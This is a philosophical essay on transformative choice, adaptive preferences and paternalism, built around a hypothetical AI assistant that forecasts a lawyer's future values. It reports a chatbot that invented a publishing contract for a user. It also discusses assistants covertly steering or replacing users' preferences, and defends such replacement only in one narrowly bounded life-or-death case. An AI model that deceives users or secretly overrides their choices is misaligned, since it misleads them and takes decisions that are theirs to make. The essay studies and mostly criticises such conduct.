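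Interfering with someone's choice is sometimes permissible. If someone wants to go on a killing spree to find out what it is like, others may clearly stop him without knowing how he would experience it. A better account of when people may interfere can't depend on knowing whether the experience will be good or bad, or on future interests and consequences that nobody can know. It must also settle whether the duty not to interfere is owed to the present or the future person.

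Akhlaghi answers that people have a right to revelatory autonomy, which is the right to decide for themselves whether to make a transformative choice and discover through it how their lives will go and who they will become. The present person holds this right because she is the one facing the choice. Akhlaghi bases the right on the value of self-making, since people can see themselves as their own partly because they chose some of the experiences that formed them.

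Other moral reasons can outweigh the right. The wrongness of killing outweighs a would-be killer's right to discover who he would become, and the duty to protect a friend from gratuitous harm may justify stopping her from mutilating herself. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to affect someone's core values, so stopping a person from going to university needs much more justification than stopping her from eating her first cheeseburger.

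Accurate prediction would remove part of this argument. If an AI system could tell Shireen how Siavash would fare, she would have the knowledge that the rejected answers require, but she would still have to decide which version of Siavash counted. Self-making would also still have value, because a person who knew exactly who she would become, and chose it, would have more control over her life than one who chose without knowing. On this view, the important thing is that she makes the choice, which a forecast can inform without replacing.

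Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reject the right itself. They point out that Akhlaghi gives little argument for it beyond calling it highly plausible, and say his account handles ignorance no better than its rivals. There is a good case for the second criticism. If the strength of the right depends on how far a choice is likely to change someone, Shireen must estimate that before she can know what would outweigh it. They also argue that the right covers many transformative choices to which it can't apply, and protects many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. For example, a man moving back to a city he knows well has much the same claim to decide for himself as one moving there for the first time.

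They still accept what they see as Akhlaghi's main insight, that interfering with others' transformative choices is justified much less often than people suppose. This is probably the part worth keeping. Mara's claim to decide about the committee seat doesn't depend on whether partnership would transform her, but if it might, the assistant has one more reason to doubt that it knows best.

### A right to stay as one is

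Akhlaghi's right protects people who want to change, whereas Mara at 34 wants to go on as she is. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a matching right to refuse transformation, which he calls self-affirmative autonomy. His first example adapts *The Terminator*. A man from the future tells Sarah Connor that she must have a child, because her son will save humanity. Silver thinks that demanding this would wrong her, even if she ought to have the child.

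Silver's more ordinary example is closer to Mara's situation. Samuel is seventeen, a strong student with enough credits to skip his last year of school and start university. Suppose his parents could force him to go, and he would be happier if they did. Silver thinks they would still wrong him, because Samuel is entitled to affirm the person he has made himself so far, even if a different Samuel would be better off. Silver bases this on self-authorship, which he regards as necessary for having values of one's own at all, not just as something people enjoy. If he is right, Mara still has a legitimate complaint about being steered, even if the forecast of her happiness is accurate.

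Silver considers a simpler explanation, that people have a right to carry out their existing plans. He replies that forcing a transformation on a young adult with no plans would still seem wrong. Mara does have plans, so either explanation would support her.

On Silver's view, the right gives less protection to people who have only just become autonomous, because they have little autonomous history to affirm. He accepts this, but it is hard to believe in the case of an eighteen-year-old whose assistant is trying to remake her. The right also can't guarantee that Mara stays the same, since five more years of practice, or the partnership itself, might change her just as much. It can protect her from a transformation that someone else imposes, but not from gradual changes she doesn't notice.

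### Opting, converting and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described these choices before Paul did. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) explains the comparison with a trip to the supermarket. Planning the week's meals is a medium-sized decision, and people can weigh the pros and cons. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small one, and they simply pick. A big decision may change the beliefs and desires a person would use to weigh the options, so Ullmann-Margalit calls making one "opting."

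Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having them. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. She asks who could say whether he had decided correctly, since the person he was before and the person he became would give different answers.

She thinks such decisions can't be rational in the usual sense but may still be reasonable. A couple can live together before they marry, which makes the change less abrupt and easier to reverse. Christiano's small steps, such as a trial term of teaching, would do the same for Mara.

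Small steps have their own danger, which Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting. A person who drifts makes one small decision after another without seeing that together they commit her to a different life. Suppose the assistant suggests that Mara take on another trainee, then skip a dinner with clients, then sign up for an evening course. Each suggestion is harmless on its own, but two years later she is no longer a candidate for partner. A trial term is different because Mara knows what she is testing and can still go back.

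Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting. The user sees ranked options, accepts a recommendation and feels that she has chosen, but the system has already determined which futures seem realistic. Ji also adapts Ullmann-Margalit's idea of converting, in which a new outlook overtakes a person's agency. With AI, this happens when someone adopts a future shaped by the system as her own before she has had a chance to test or dispute it. For example, if the assistant told Mara every night that she was a born teacher, she might come to say so herself.

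Ji worries mainly about what repeated guidance of this kind does to people. To choose a direction in life, people need to be able to imagine possible futures, try them out and revise them, an ability they develop with help from families, teachers and role models. Ji calls this ability meta-capacity, and draws on Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person works towards a value she only partly grasps. A system that quickly turns a vague hope into a finished plan may leave this ability undeveloped.

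The examples only partly support the worry. A security guard in Guangdong, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts, spent months talking to a chatbot that praised his work. It promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and told him where to meet an agent, but it had invented both the contract and the meeting. Afterwards he printed more than five hundred pages of chat records and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. The fabrication was cruel, and wrong by ordinary standards of honesty. Ji's other example, a student who chooses computer science just as AI is reorganizing entry-level programming, involves no deception, and the trouble comes from the job market, not an adviser. Neither case shows that people who use AI lose the ability to make big choices. Ji is more convincing about how an accurate forecast can mislead. "90 percent" may be the correct chance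 that Mara would be glad, yet sound like an answer to the question of who she should become.

Ji sets three requirements for AI systems that take part in such decisions:

- Existential honesty means admitting what prediction can't settle. Mara's assistant would have to say which idea of a good life its forecast assumes and which alternatives it left out, as well as how confident it is.
- Ecological rationality means fitting the guidance to a person's circumstances. Mara has savings, colleagues and a profession to return to, so she can treat the forecast as one opinion among several. For someone with no trusted advisers and no money to recover from a mistake, the same forecast might be the only map available.
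- Counterfactual reparation means attending to the futures that a recommendation closes off. The company behind the assistant should keep a record of the assumptions behind its advice and help people return to paths they gave up because of it.

Reparation would be hard in Mara's case. If she left the firm on overconfident advice and regretted it at 39, the company could pay for retraining or help her find another legal job, but it couldn't give her back the chance she had at 34. Ji also asks designers to keep alternatives visible before a person makes an irreversible choice, which would help Mara more than any later remedy.

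## Preferences shaped by bad circumstances

Leaving Mara to change in her own way seems right partly because she has savings, a profession and people to talk to. Many others form their values while hungry, frightened or treated as inferior, and come to want only what those conditions allow. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it forms in response to limited or unjust options. If a woman learned as a child to expect less than her brothers, an assistant that serves her wishes may be serving the people who taught her that. This is probably the most serious challenge to respecting a person's own process of value change, because the process itself may have gone wrong.

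### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster described the problem in "Sour grapes", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them out of his reach.

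Elster contrasts this adaptation with deliberate character planning, which Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A person who plans her character notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want what she can have. Adaptation relieves the same frustration without her noticing. The results often differ too. A man in an imperfect marriage might adapt by dwelling on the faults of the women who rejected him, whereas character planning would lead him to cultivate his wife's good points. Adaptation also tends to go too far, leaving people wanting less than they could get.

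Learning differs from adaptation. If a farm worker moves to the city and discovers that he likes it, he should still like it after moving back to the countryside. If he has merely adapted to the city, he will prefer the countryside again once he returns.

Elster tentatively adds a condition for autonomous preferences. When the available options change, a person may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start ranking things she used to be indifferent between, but she shouldn't reverse a strict preference. In his example, a free man would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. An AI system with a long record of someone's choices could look for such reversals. But learning can also reverse a preference, as it might if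 Mara tried teaching, so a reversal would only be a reason to ask the person about it.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never explains why planning one's preferences is better than adapting them. Consciousness can't be the whole difference, because people don't consciously decide to feel hungry and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy. Nor is it enough for a person's desires to be shaped by her wishes about them. In Marilyn Friedman's example, a wife suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes because she wishes to be obedient. Colburn proposes that a preference is adaptive when it is covertly influenced, meaning it has an explanation the person cannot be aware of. The fox, for example, could hardly keep believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they were too high. An assistant could therefore offer someone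 the suspected explanation and see whether the preference survives. But this test could miss an oppressed person who knows exactly why she wants so little and still wants no more.

### People content with little

In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes two Indian women who put up with mistreatment. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest or spend time wishing for anything else. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband because she thought abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. She eventually left and now helps other women report abuse to the police.

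The economist Amartya Sen cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6 percent of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. The survey recorded how people described their health, not what they wanted, and some widows may have been reluctant to complain. Even so, an AI system that assigned nurses by self-reported health would select widowers at about eighteen times the rate of widows.

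People's desires can be as misleading as their reports. Sen and Williams point out that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, but it would be absurd to conclude that freedom has no value for her.

Nussbaum looks for a position between two extremes. Subjective welfarism gives every existing preference equal standing, so it offers no reason to change Jayamma's wages, because she accepts them. What Nussbaum calls platonism treats people's wants as irrelevant to what is good, so Jayamma's opinion of any reform wouldn't count. Nussbaum also met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they didn't think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Asked about the biggest change,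 they answered together, "We are cleaner now." They had become more discontented, but they wouldn't have chosen to go back.

Elster makes a similar argument about the Industrial Revolution, which may have raised people's wants faster than their incomes, leaving them less satisfied than their grandparents but unwilling to return to their grandparents' lives. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction would have to prefer the old society. Elster thinks this is wrong, because a gain in autonomy can be worth some frustration. An AI system trained only to keep its users satisfied would have the same problem as the utilitarian. It would have no reason to tell Jayamma that she was underpaid, since she would be less content once she knew.

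### Four tests for a defective preference

Adjusting to what is possible is often sensible. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Giving up that wish fits the story of the fox, but it did her no harm. She concludes that Elster's test, which concerns how a preference formed, rules out too many preferences. She thinks what the preference is for matters more. It is bad for people to stop wanting central goods that they have a right to, such as health, physical safety and equal standing as citizens. Her political goal is to make sure people can have these goods, which they may then decline to use, as when someone with enough food chooses to fast.

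This test requires someone to draw up a list of central goods. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) examines how far Nussbaum's account relies on perfectionism, the idea that some ways of living are better than others regardless of what people want.

The philosopher Serene Khader considers a preference suspect if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she probably wouldn't have formed it under better ones. Because the standard covers only basic flourishing, people from different cultures can agree on much of it. If a preference is suspect, that is a reason to talk to the person about it, and she may turn out to have good grounds for it.

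Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that a preference's content can't explain why it lacks autonomy. If someone used unjust means to turn a person's bad preferences into good ones, the good ones still wouldn't be fully hers. Enoch instead looks at the preference's history, and considers it less autonomous if an injustice against the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The words "in the appropriate way" exclude cases where the injustice is incidental to the preference. For example, if a kidnapper locks a man in a room that happens to contain a piano and the man comes to love playing it, that love can still be his own. The loss of autonomy is greater when the injustice is more serious or played a larger part. It can also be repaired, perhaps when the person understands where the preference came from and endorses it anyway.

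Enoch also insists on asking which alternatives someone prefers an option to. A woman in a polygamous community may choose to become a man's third wife because her alternative is to stay single and be stigmatized. If she would choose a marriage of equals were one available, her preference isn't adaptive, since she is picking the best of some bad options. Consenting to the marriage also doesn't mean she consents to having so few options.

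### One woman, four verdicts

Enoch's main example is a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. The table applies the four tests to her and to variations on her story.

| Why she eats too little | Elster | Nussbaum | Khader | Enoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She grew up with the rule that women eat last, and never wanted more | Unclear | Defective | Suspect | Defective |
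| Her family refused her a fair share, so she deliberately trained herself not to want it | Sound | Defective | Suspect | Defective unless she has made it her own |
| In a famine that was nobody's fault, she stopped wanting enough food without noticing the change | Defective | Defective | Suspect | Not defective on grounds of injustice |
| She wants a fair share but would lose her home if she took it | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound |

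The fox wanted the grapes before he gave them up, but the woman in the first row never wanted a fair share, so it is hard to know what Elster would say about her. Enoch doubts that Elster's original definition covers cases of oppression. In the second row, she has planned her character, which Elster thinks can improve a person's welfare without reducing her autonomy. His view seems too favorable here, because her self-control doesn't make her family's refusal fairer or her diet less dangerous.

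Enoch's test gives a different result from the others in the famine case. Nobody wronged her, so her preference could be fully autonomous unless something else undermined it, such as a false belief about how much food she needs. This difference hardly matters to someone distributing rice, because she needs it either way. It matters more if she turns the rice down, because Enoch's test gives more reason to treat her refusal as her own.

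The tests give the same result for the last row, where the problem is her options. An outsider who stopped her from making the bargain, without finding her somewhere else to live, would leave her worse off.

An AI system that knew only what she ate couldn't tell these histories apart. Enoch's test best explains why a preference might not be fully hers, but applying it requires knowing how she came to have the preference and what counts as an injustice. Khader's test is probably more useful to an assistant, because it starts with things that are easier to observe, such as hunger and poverty, and leads to a conversation with the woman.

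### Who gets the label

People who call a preference adaptive are often better off than those who have it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to using the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. Many say they are content and wouldn't want a cure. Everyone adapts to the body they have, so adaptation alone is not a reason to discount this testimony. A sceptic who discounts it must already assume that disability makes life worse, which is the question the testimony bears on.

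Barnes's objection applies less to the Bengal widows, because a doctor can check for malnutrition without asking how they feel about it. The objection is strongest when people disagree about whether a condition is bad at all.

Being content with a condition is also different from preferring it. Enoch cites Peter Railton's discussion of people with permanent colostomy bags, who are happier than they had expected to be but would still rather live without them. An assistant would be wrong to treat their contentment as a preference for the condition, or to assume that they are miserable.

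Khader warns against treating women with adaptive preferences as if they had no agency. A woman who accepts bad terms may be bargaining shrewdly from a weak position, and even if oppression has distorted one of her preferences, she may judge other matters perfectly well. The survey study *Adaptive Preferences* asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought she had adapted, but tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to who she was. This suggests that people can recognize adaptation without thinking less of the person, though public opinion can't settle whether she is free. Enoch agrees that a preference can lack autonomy without making the person who holds it any less of an agent. He blames her situation, and often the people who put her in it.

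Terlazzo has also argued that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another. For example, a sixteen-year-old might want to be a doctor, but her parents take her out of school to be married, and by forty she is devoted to her household and wants nothing else. From her perspective at sixteen, it would have been better to become someone who loved medicine, but at forty the life she now cares about may be better for her than a place at medical school. The argument doesn't excuse the parents, but it does mean that an assistant could have good reason to help the girl stay in school and no reason to treat the woman's devotion as a mistake.

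### Discounting, widening and replacing

An AI system that encounters an adaptive preference could give it less weight as evidence of what is good or fair. It could give the person more options by helping her find information, money or a safe place to live. Or it could make her want something else.

Discounting such a preference is easiest to defend when the question is what others owe the person who holds it. A system that plans health care shouldn't take the widows' answers as proof that they need fewer nurses, and one that advises on wages shouldn't treat Jayamma's silence as agreement. Neither system would be overriding a choice. Discounting a refusal is riskier. Enoch thinks that if injustice shaped the woman's wish to go hungry, there is less reason, and perhaps none, to protect her choice as an expression of her deep commitments. But overriding it could still violate her sovereignty,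 and he stresses that a lack of autonomy isn't in itself a reason to interfere. Anyone who wanted to make her eat would need a further reason, such as danger to her life.

Widening her options has the best support because it helps her whichever history is true. It also provides some evidence about the preference. If she eats more once she has her own income and somewhere to go, the old preference was probably adaptive, or she had been accepting the best terms she could get. If she keeps to her diet for years with good alternatives available, the preference is more likely to be her own, though habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. An assistant could widen Jayamma's options by explaining the wage law or finding her a kiln that pays women equally, and leave the decision to her.

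Other people formed the woman's wants without giving her a say, and a system that secretly replaced them would repeat that wrong, though with better motives. Elster condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants "out of hand" on grounds of autonomy. Even if the system knew that her preference was defective, it wouldn't know what should replace it. With a fairer childhood, she might have become a cook, a trade unionist or a nun who fasts, so whoever chose her new values would be guessing or using their own.

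Predicted preferences can be adaptive too. Suppose Mara's firm rarely promotes women. After being passed over for five years, she might decide that partners lead empty lives, take up teaching and be glad of it. If the assistant had predicted this, it would have been right, but her new preference would be sour grapes, shaped by injustice. If the assistant moved her into teaching now, she would lose her chance at partnership before the firm had even turned her down. Bad circumstances are therefore a reason to distrust some predicted preferences as well as some present ones, and they give the assistant no general reason to favour Mara's later self.

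The case for replacing someone's preferences is strongest when nothing else would change them. The hungry woman might refuse food, money and conversation because she believes a good wife would, and not object at all to how her family treats her. Giving her more options achieves little if she can't see herself as entitled to them. Nussbaum thinks that Jayamma and Vasanti at first had no idea of themselves as people with rights. Leaving the hungry woman alone would let those who wronged her determine what she wants, and she might die. If an AI system could give her enough self-regard to want to eat, she might later understand what it had done and endorse it. On Enoch's view, that kind of endorsement can make a preference one's own.

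This is a good argument for doing more than making food available. The programme in Andhra Pradesh set out to change what women expected from life, and the women who spoke to Nussbaum were glad of it. But they knew about the programme and could judge its results. An assistant that argued openly with the hungry woman, or introduced her to others who had left similar marriages, would be trying to change her values without bypassing her judgment. Covertly replacing her values would be defensible, if ever, only when her life was in danger, every open approach had failed and there was little doubt about how she came to want so little. Her gratitude afterwards would be weak evidence that the change was right, since Beth might also thank the dean. Even in that extreme case, the argument would justify restoring her will to eat but not choosing the rest of her values.

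## When overriding or steering someone is paternalistic

Secretly restoring the hungry woman's will to eat would be paternalism even if it saved her life. That alone doesn't make it wrong, since few people would blame a husband for hiding sleeping pills from his depressed wife. But paternalism needs a justification, and philosophers disagree about why.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his account, one party treats another paternalistically, by doing something or by failing to do it, if three conditions hold:

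- The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person hasn't consented to it.
- The first party does it only because they believe it will improve the other person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

Turning down Mara's committee seat because she will be happier teaching meets all three conditions. Steering her into teaching because the assistant's maker sells courses to new teachers fails the third, so it would be exploitation, not paternalism. Omissions also count as interference, and Dworkin's examples include withholding information that a person has a right to have. An assistant that drafts Mara's memos but hides its forecast to spare her feelings may therefore be treating her paternalistically, even though it is serving her stated aim.

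### Mill's reasons, one at a time

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force a competent adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good. As Michael Cholbi notes, Mill did allow reasoning, persuading and entreating, so he would let the assistant argue with Mara. Mill had several reasons for ruling out compulsion, and better prediction weakens some of them more than others.

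According to Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), Mill's main argument against paternalism was that people are the best judges of their own interests. They care most about how their lives go, and they know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else does. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. Sunstein thinks psychology has damaged this argument, because people must predict how they will feel in order to choose well, and they often get this wrong. For example, a car buyer might refuse a $75 safety package with a rear-view camera out of unrealistic optimism.

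An assistant that forecast Mara's satisfaction better than she could would further weaken this argument against interference. Mara would still care more about the result than the assistant's maker, because she has to live with it, but good enough safeguards would answer that concern. Dworkin's earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, concludes that arguments of this kind can support only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban.

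Mill also thought that judgment, like a muscle, grows stronger with use, and that someone who lets others plan her life needs only the ability to imitate. This reason for letting people choose holds even when predictions are accurate, since a correct decision made for Mara gives her no practice. But it applies mainly when people hand over decisions habitually. Losing one decision would hardly weaken the judgment of a lawyer who makes dozens a day.

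Of Mill's arguments, the one from individuality holds up best. He thought that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if another way would be better in itself. This allows that someone else might know of a better life, so a machine that finds one doesn't refute it. A critic could rightly answer that if individuality is part of welfare, a complete forecast of welfare would already account for its loss. But the assistant has predicted only that Mara would be glad of the change, and she could be glad of a life that was less her own.

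Finally, Mill wanted people to try different ways of living because nobody knows in advance which ones are good. Prediction still depends on such experiments. The assistant's forecast for Mara relies on what happened to lawyers like her, both those who left and those who stayed. If assistants moved everyone with her profile into teaching at 34, there would soon be no recent cases of people who had stayed, and the forecasts might go wrong without anyone being able to tell. This reason against the shortcut gets stronger as more people use the same system. But it mostly concerns what others could learn from Mara's life, so it doesn't explain why the shortcut would wrong *her*.

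### Voluntary choices and chosen ends

Mill himself allowed people to hold back a man about to step onto a damaged bridge if they had no way to warn him. Joel Feinberg developed this idea into soft paternalism, which allows others to step in when a choice isn't fully voluntary, or to find out whether it is. They may supply information and point out mistakes in reasoning, but if the person then makes a voluntary choice, they must respect it. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop the man even if he knew the bridge was damaged and wanted to cross.

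Soft paternalism would let the assistant check whether Mara knows how late partners work, or whether she is deciding after three nights without sleep. If she is rested and informed and still wants the partnership, soft paternalism gives the assistant no reason to go further. She may be wrong about how she will feel at 39, but that doesn't make her choice involuntary. People who marry or emigrate can be wrong about their future feelings too, and we still consider their choices voluntary.

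Dworkin treats whether the interference concerns means or ends as a separate question. A weak paternalist would force a driver to wear a seat belt if the driver cares more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist would also force a motorcyclist to wear a helmet even if she cares more about the wind in her hair than about safety, on the grounds that her priorities are mistaken. Mara wants the partnership for its own sake, and she wants it voluntarily. Overriding her would therefore be both hard and strong paternalism, which is the most difficult combination to defend.

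In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly defends coercive paternalism as a way to help people achieve their own goals. Most smokers, for example, want long and healthy lives, but they misjudge the risk or give in to the next cigarette. Conly thinks the government should ban things that predictably lead people to defeat their own long-term aims, if the ban would work without imposing an unreasonable burden. She doesn't think nudges are more respectful, because they manipulate people and still leave many of them making the same mistake.

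Much of this is convincing. Many people already accept compulsory pensions and seat belts. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that even those who prefer nudges might support a ban or a mandate if the evidence were very strong. If Mara were working herself into a heart attack for the sake of a long retirement, Conly's argument would be a serious reason to stop her. But the argument depends on the person's own aims, and Mara's aim is the partnership. To override that aim, the assistant would need Sunstein's further claim that even the ends people choose can make their lives go worse, which can rebut the presumption in favour of their choices. His examples are early death and serious illness, and a decent career in law is not comparable to either.

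### The insult

Some philosophers think paternalism wrongs people mainly by insulting them. Seana Shiffrin (2000) described it as substituting one's own judgment or agency for another person's in matters that are properly theirs. One of her examples is a friend who refuses to help with some shelves because he thinks the person asking relies too much on others. The refusal insults that person without restricting their liberty. Jonathan Quong likewise defines paternalism by its motive, a negative judgment about someone's ability to make good decisions for themselves. He thinks acting on this judgment treats a free and equal adult as having a lower status.

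But the negative judgment may be true. Conly, quoted by Sunstein, points out that nobody finds it insulting to assume that the man on the street can't do quantum mechanics. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues against Quong that a state doesn't diminish a citizen's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgment about her abilities. It adds that general laws carry less risk of stigma because they don't single anyone out. Mill distrusted general rules because they fit individuals badly. A personal AI can solve that problem by studying Mara closely, but its decision is then about her in particular, so by the paper's reasoning it carries more risk of stigma than a national pension scheme does.

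Conly's reply is right about prediction. Mara can admit that the assistant forecasts her moods better than she does, just as she admits that a radiologist reads X-rays better. But it doesn't follow that the assistant should decide for her. Adults each get one vote however badly they predict a policy's effects, because their standing to vote doesn't depend on their skill. The insult view is most plausible as a claim about standing, and making the assistant more accurate wouldn't refute that claim.

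Cholbi tries to explain why some paternalism is worse than the rest. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* summarizes his view that people have three powers, which are to see ends as worth choosing, to select among them, and to carry out their choices. Interfering with the first is the hardest to justify because that power does the most to shape who someone is. By this ranking, a drug that made Mara love classrooms would be worse than a slanted comparison of the two careers, which would be worse than turning down the seat.

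*Future Selves* gives two counterexamples. In the first, a recovered alcoholic runs an elaborate censorship campaign so that her adult child never sees drinking as worth choosing. If the child drank, they might in fifty years be ill, depressed and so changed that drinking now would be almost like harming another person. In that case, her interference may not be wrong, even though it targets the first power. In the second, doctors want to give a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion that he doesn't need to survive. They could hypnotize him so that he never thinks about transfusions, or so that he can't move. Paralysing him seems at least as bad as controlling his thoughts, although it affects only the third power.

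Cholbi's ranking is therefore a rough guide at best. But the first counterexample doesn't help Mara's assistant, because neither law nor teaching puts her future self at risk of anything as serious as liver failure.

### Serving the person's own better preferences

A defender of shortcuts might argue that if the assistant serves Mara's idealized preferences, it doesn't override anyone, because those preferences are still hers.

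Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, considers a similar claim in medicine. Mr. R., who is 42, falls from a horse and will be paralysed and on a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death. An intern wants to refuse, believing that Mr. R. isn't himself. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, since the intern appeals to Mr. R.'s own values rather than society's. He thinks it is easier to justify than the external kind, but it is still paternalism because it goes against what Mr. R. judges best now. It also matters whether Mr. R. could come to recognize the authority of those values by thinking it through.

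This seems right, but it doesn't give the assistant enough justification. The intern can point to values Mr. R. had lived by for years, whereas the assistant has only a forecast, which goes against Mara's record of favouring law.

Behavioural economists have made a similar claim about whole populations, based on research showing that people's choices depend on details that shouldn't matter. In one experiment, students given a coffee mug typically valued it at $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. If choices are this unstable, a policy meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves" can't simply use those choices as its standard. Many economists therefore try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error.

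Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly consistent agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They imagine giving him the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. This SuperReasoner knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But those facts may not determine how much health he should give up for pleasure. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore reveal no hidden preference, because he may not have one.

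The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that nobody needs to believe in an inner agent. He argued that ordinary facts about Joe, such as his concern for his health and his regret over sugar binges, show that the fruit would serve him better. *"On the Econ within"*, the reply to Hausman by Infante and colleagues, points out that Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but when he is hungry in the cafeteria, he would regret having brought only enough money for fruit. Asking Joe which of these is his true self doesn't help, since his answer may also depend on where he is.

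Another defence is that Joe's corrected preferences are those he would have if he became consistent while changing as little as possible. This avoids the inner agent, but Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, finds a gap in this kind of reasoning. Suppose someone wavers between a small flat with a short commute and a large one close to nature. Perhaps she ought to settle on one, but her existing attitudes may not determine which. An expert who chooses for her is likely to rely on the expert's own values. Thoma suspects that advocates of nudging do this when they presume that shoppers really prefer the healthier food.

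The criticism leaves room for correcting clear mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more for the same electricity are usually making one, and Thoma recommends methods that rank two options only when a person's preference between them is stable across contexts. Mara's preference may not be stable. She complains to the assistant late at night, but she might love the law at ten in the morning, when she is in court and not messaging it. If the assistant decided that only her late-night messages showed what she really wanted, it would be substituting its judgment for hers while claiming to report her own.

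### Advice that comes too early

The obvious alternative to overriding Mara is to give her reasons, which Mill allowed and most people consider the respectful way to influence someone. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even this can be paternalistic. On Tsai's account, giving reasons is paternalistic when the persuader doesn't trust the other person to find or weigh them herself, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to think about. Timing is important. If a father argues against his daughter's new boyfriend before she has had a chance to form a view, he takes away her opportunity to work it out herself, even if he is right on every point.

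Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees that such persuasion can be wrong but thinks this is simply because it goes against the person's will. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, by contrast, emphasizes that offering people reasons on moral questions is an essential way of recognizing them as rational agents. Silence can also be condescending, and the father hardly shows his daughter more respect if he says nothing because he thinks she can't cope with disagreement.

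An AI assistant makes Tsai's problem much more common. Suppose Mara says she will spend the next month thinking about whether to take the committee seat. Within seconds, the assistant could send her every argument she would have come across in that time, with replies to her likely objections. A friend can rarely do this, because friends think at about the same speed as she does.

Tsai's argument counts against sending all this unasked when nothing urgent depends on it, but not against telling Mara something she couldn't have found out by thinking, such as that the firm is about to merge. If she has to answer by Friday, the assistant should speak up before then, since otherwise the deadline might pass before she has considered the matter.

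The amount of advice also matters. Once Mara has understood an argument, hearing it again gives her no new reason, so repetition can work only by reminding her or wearing her down. A new argument every evening is harder to object to, because each one adds something. Here Harter's account is more useful than Tsai's, since the assistant can ask whether she wants to hear more and stop if she says no. A sensible assistant would raise the subject once, answer her questions, and return to it only when the facts change.

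### When Mara asks for the shortcut

Suppose Mara now says, "Work out what I would value after five more years, and act on it." If her consent is valid, Dworkin's second condition no longer holds, and acting on the request isn't paternalistic. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* lists factors that the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman use to tell harmless interventions from troubling ones, including whether the person invited the intervention and whether the provider has competitors. Mara invited this one, but an assistant that already runs her calendar, letters and savings may be hard to replace.

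Her request resembles several familiar arrangements without quite matching any of them.

| Arrangement | Example | Whose values guide it | Can the person call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | An adviser picks Mara's pension funds | Her present ones | At any time |
| Precommitment | Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast | His present ones, against a later temptation | Only once the danger has passed |
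| Irrevocable surrender | A man sells himself into slavery | His owner's | Never |
| Requested shortcut | The assistant acts on Mara's predicted values | The ones she is expected to have later | Depends on the terms |

Ulysses protects what he cares about now from a later self he distrusts. Mara would do the reverse, giving authority over her present self to a later self she doesn't yet know. The usual defence of precommitment, that it helps people stick to their own values, therefore doesn't cover her request.

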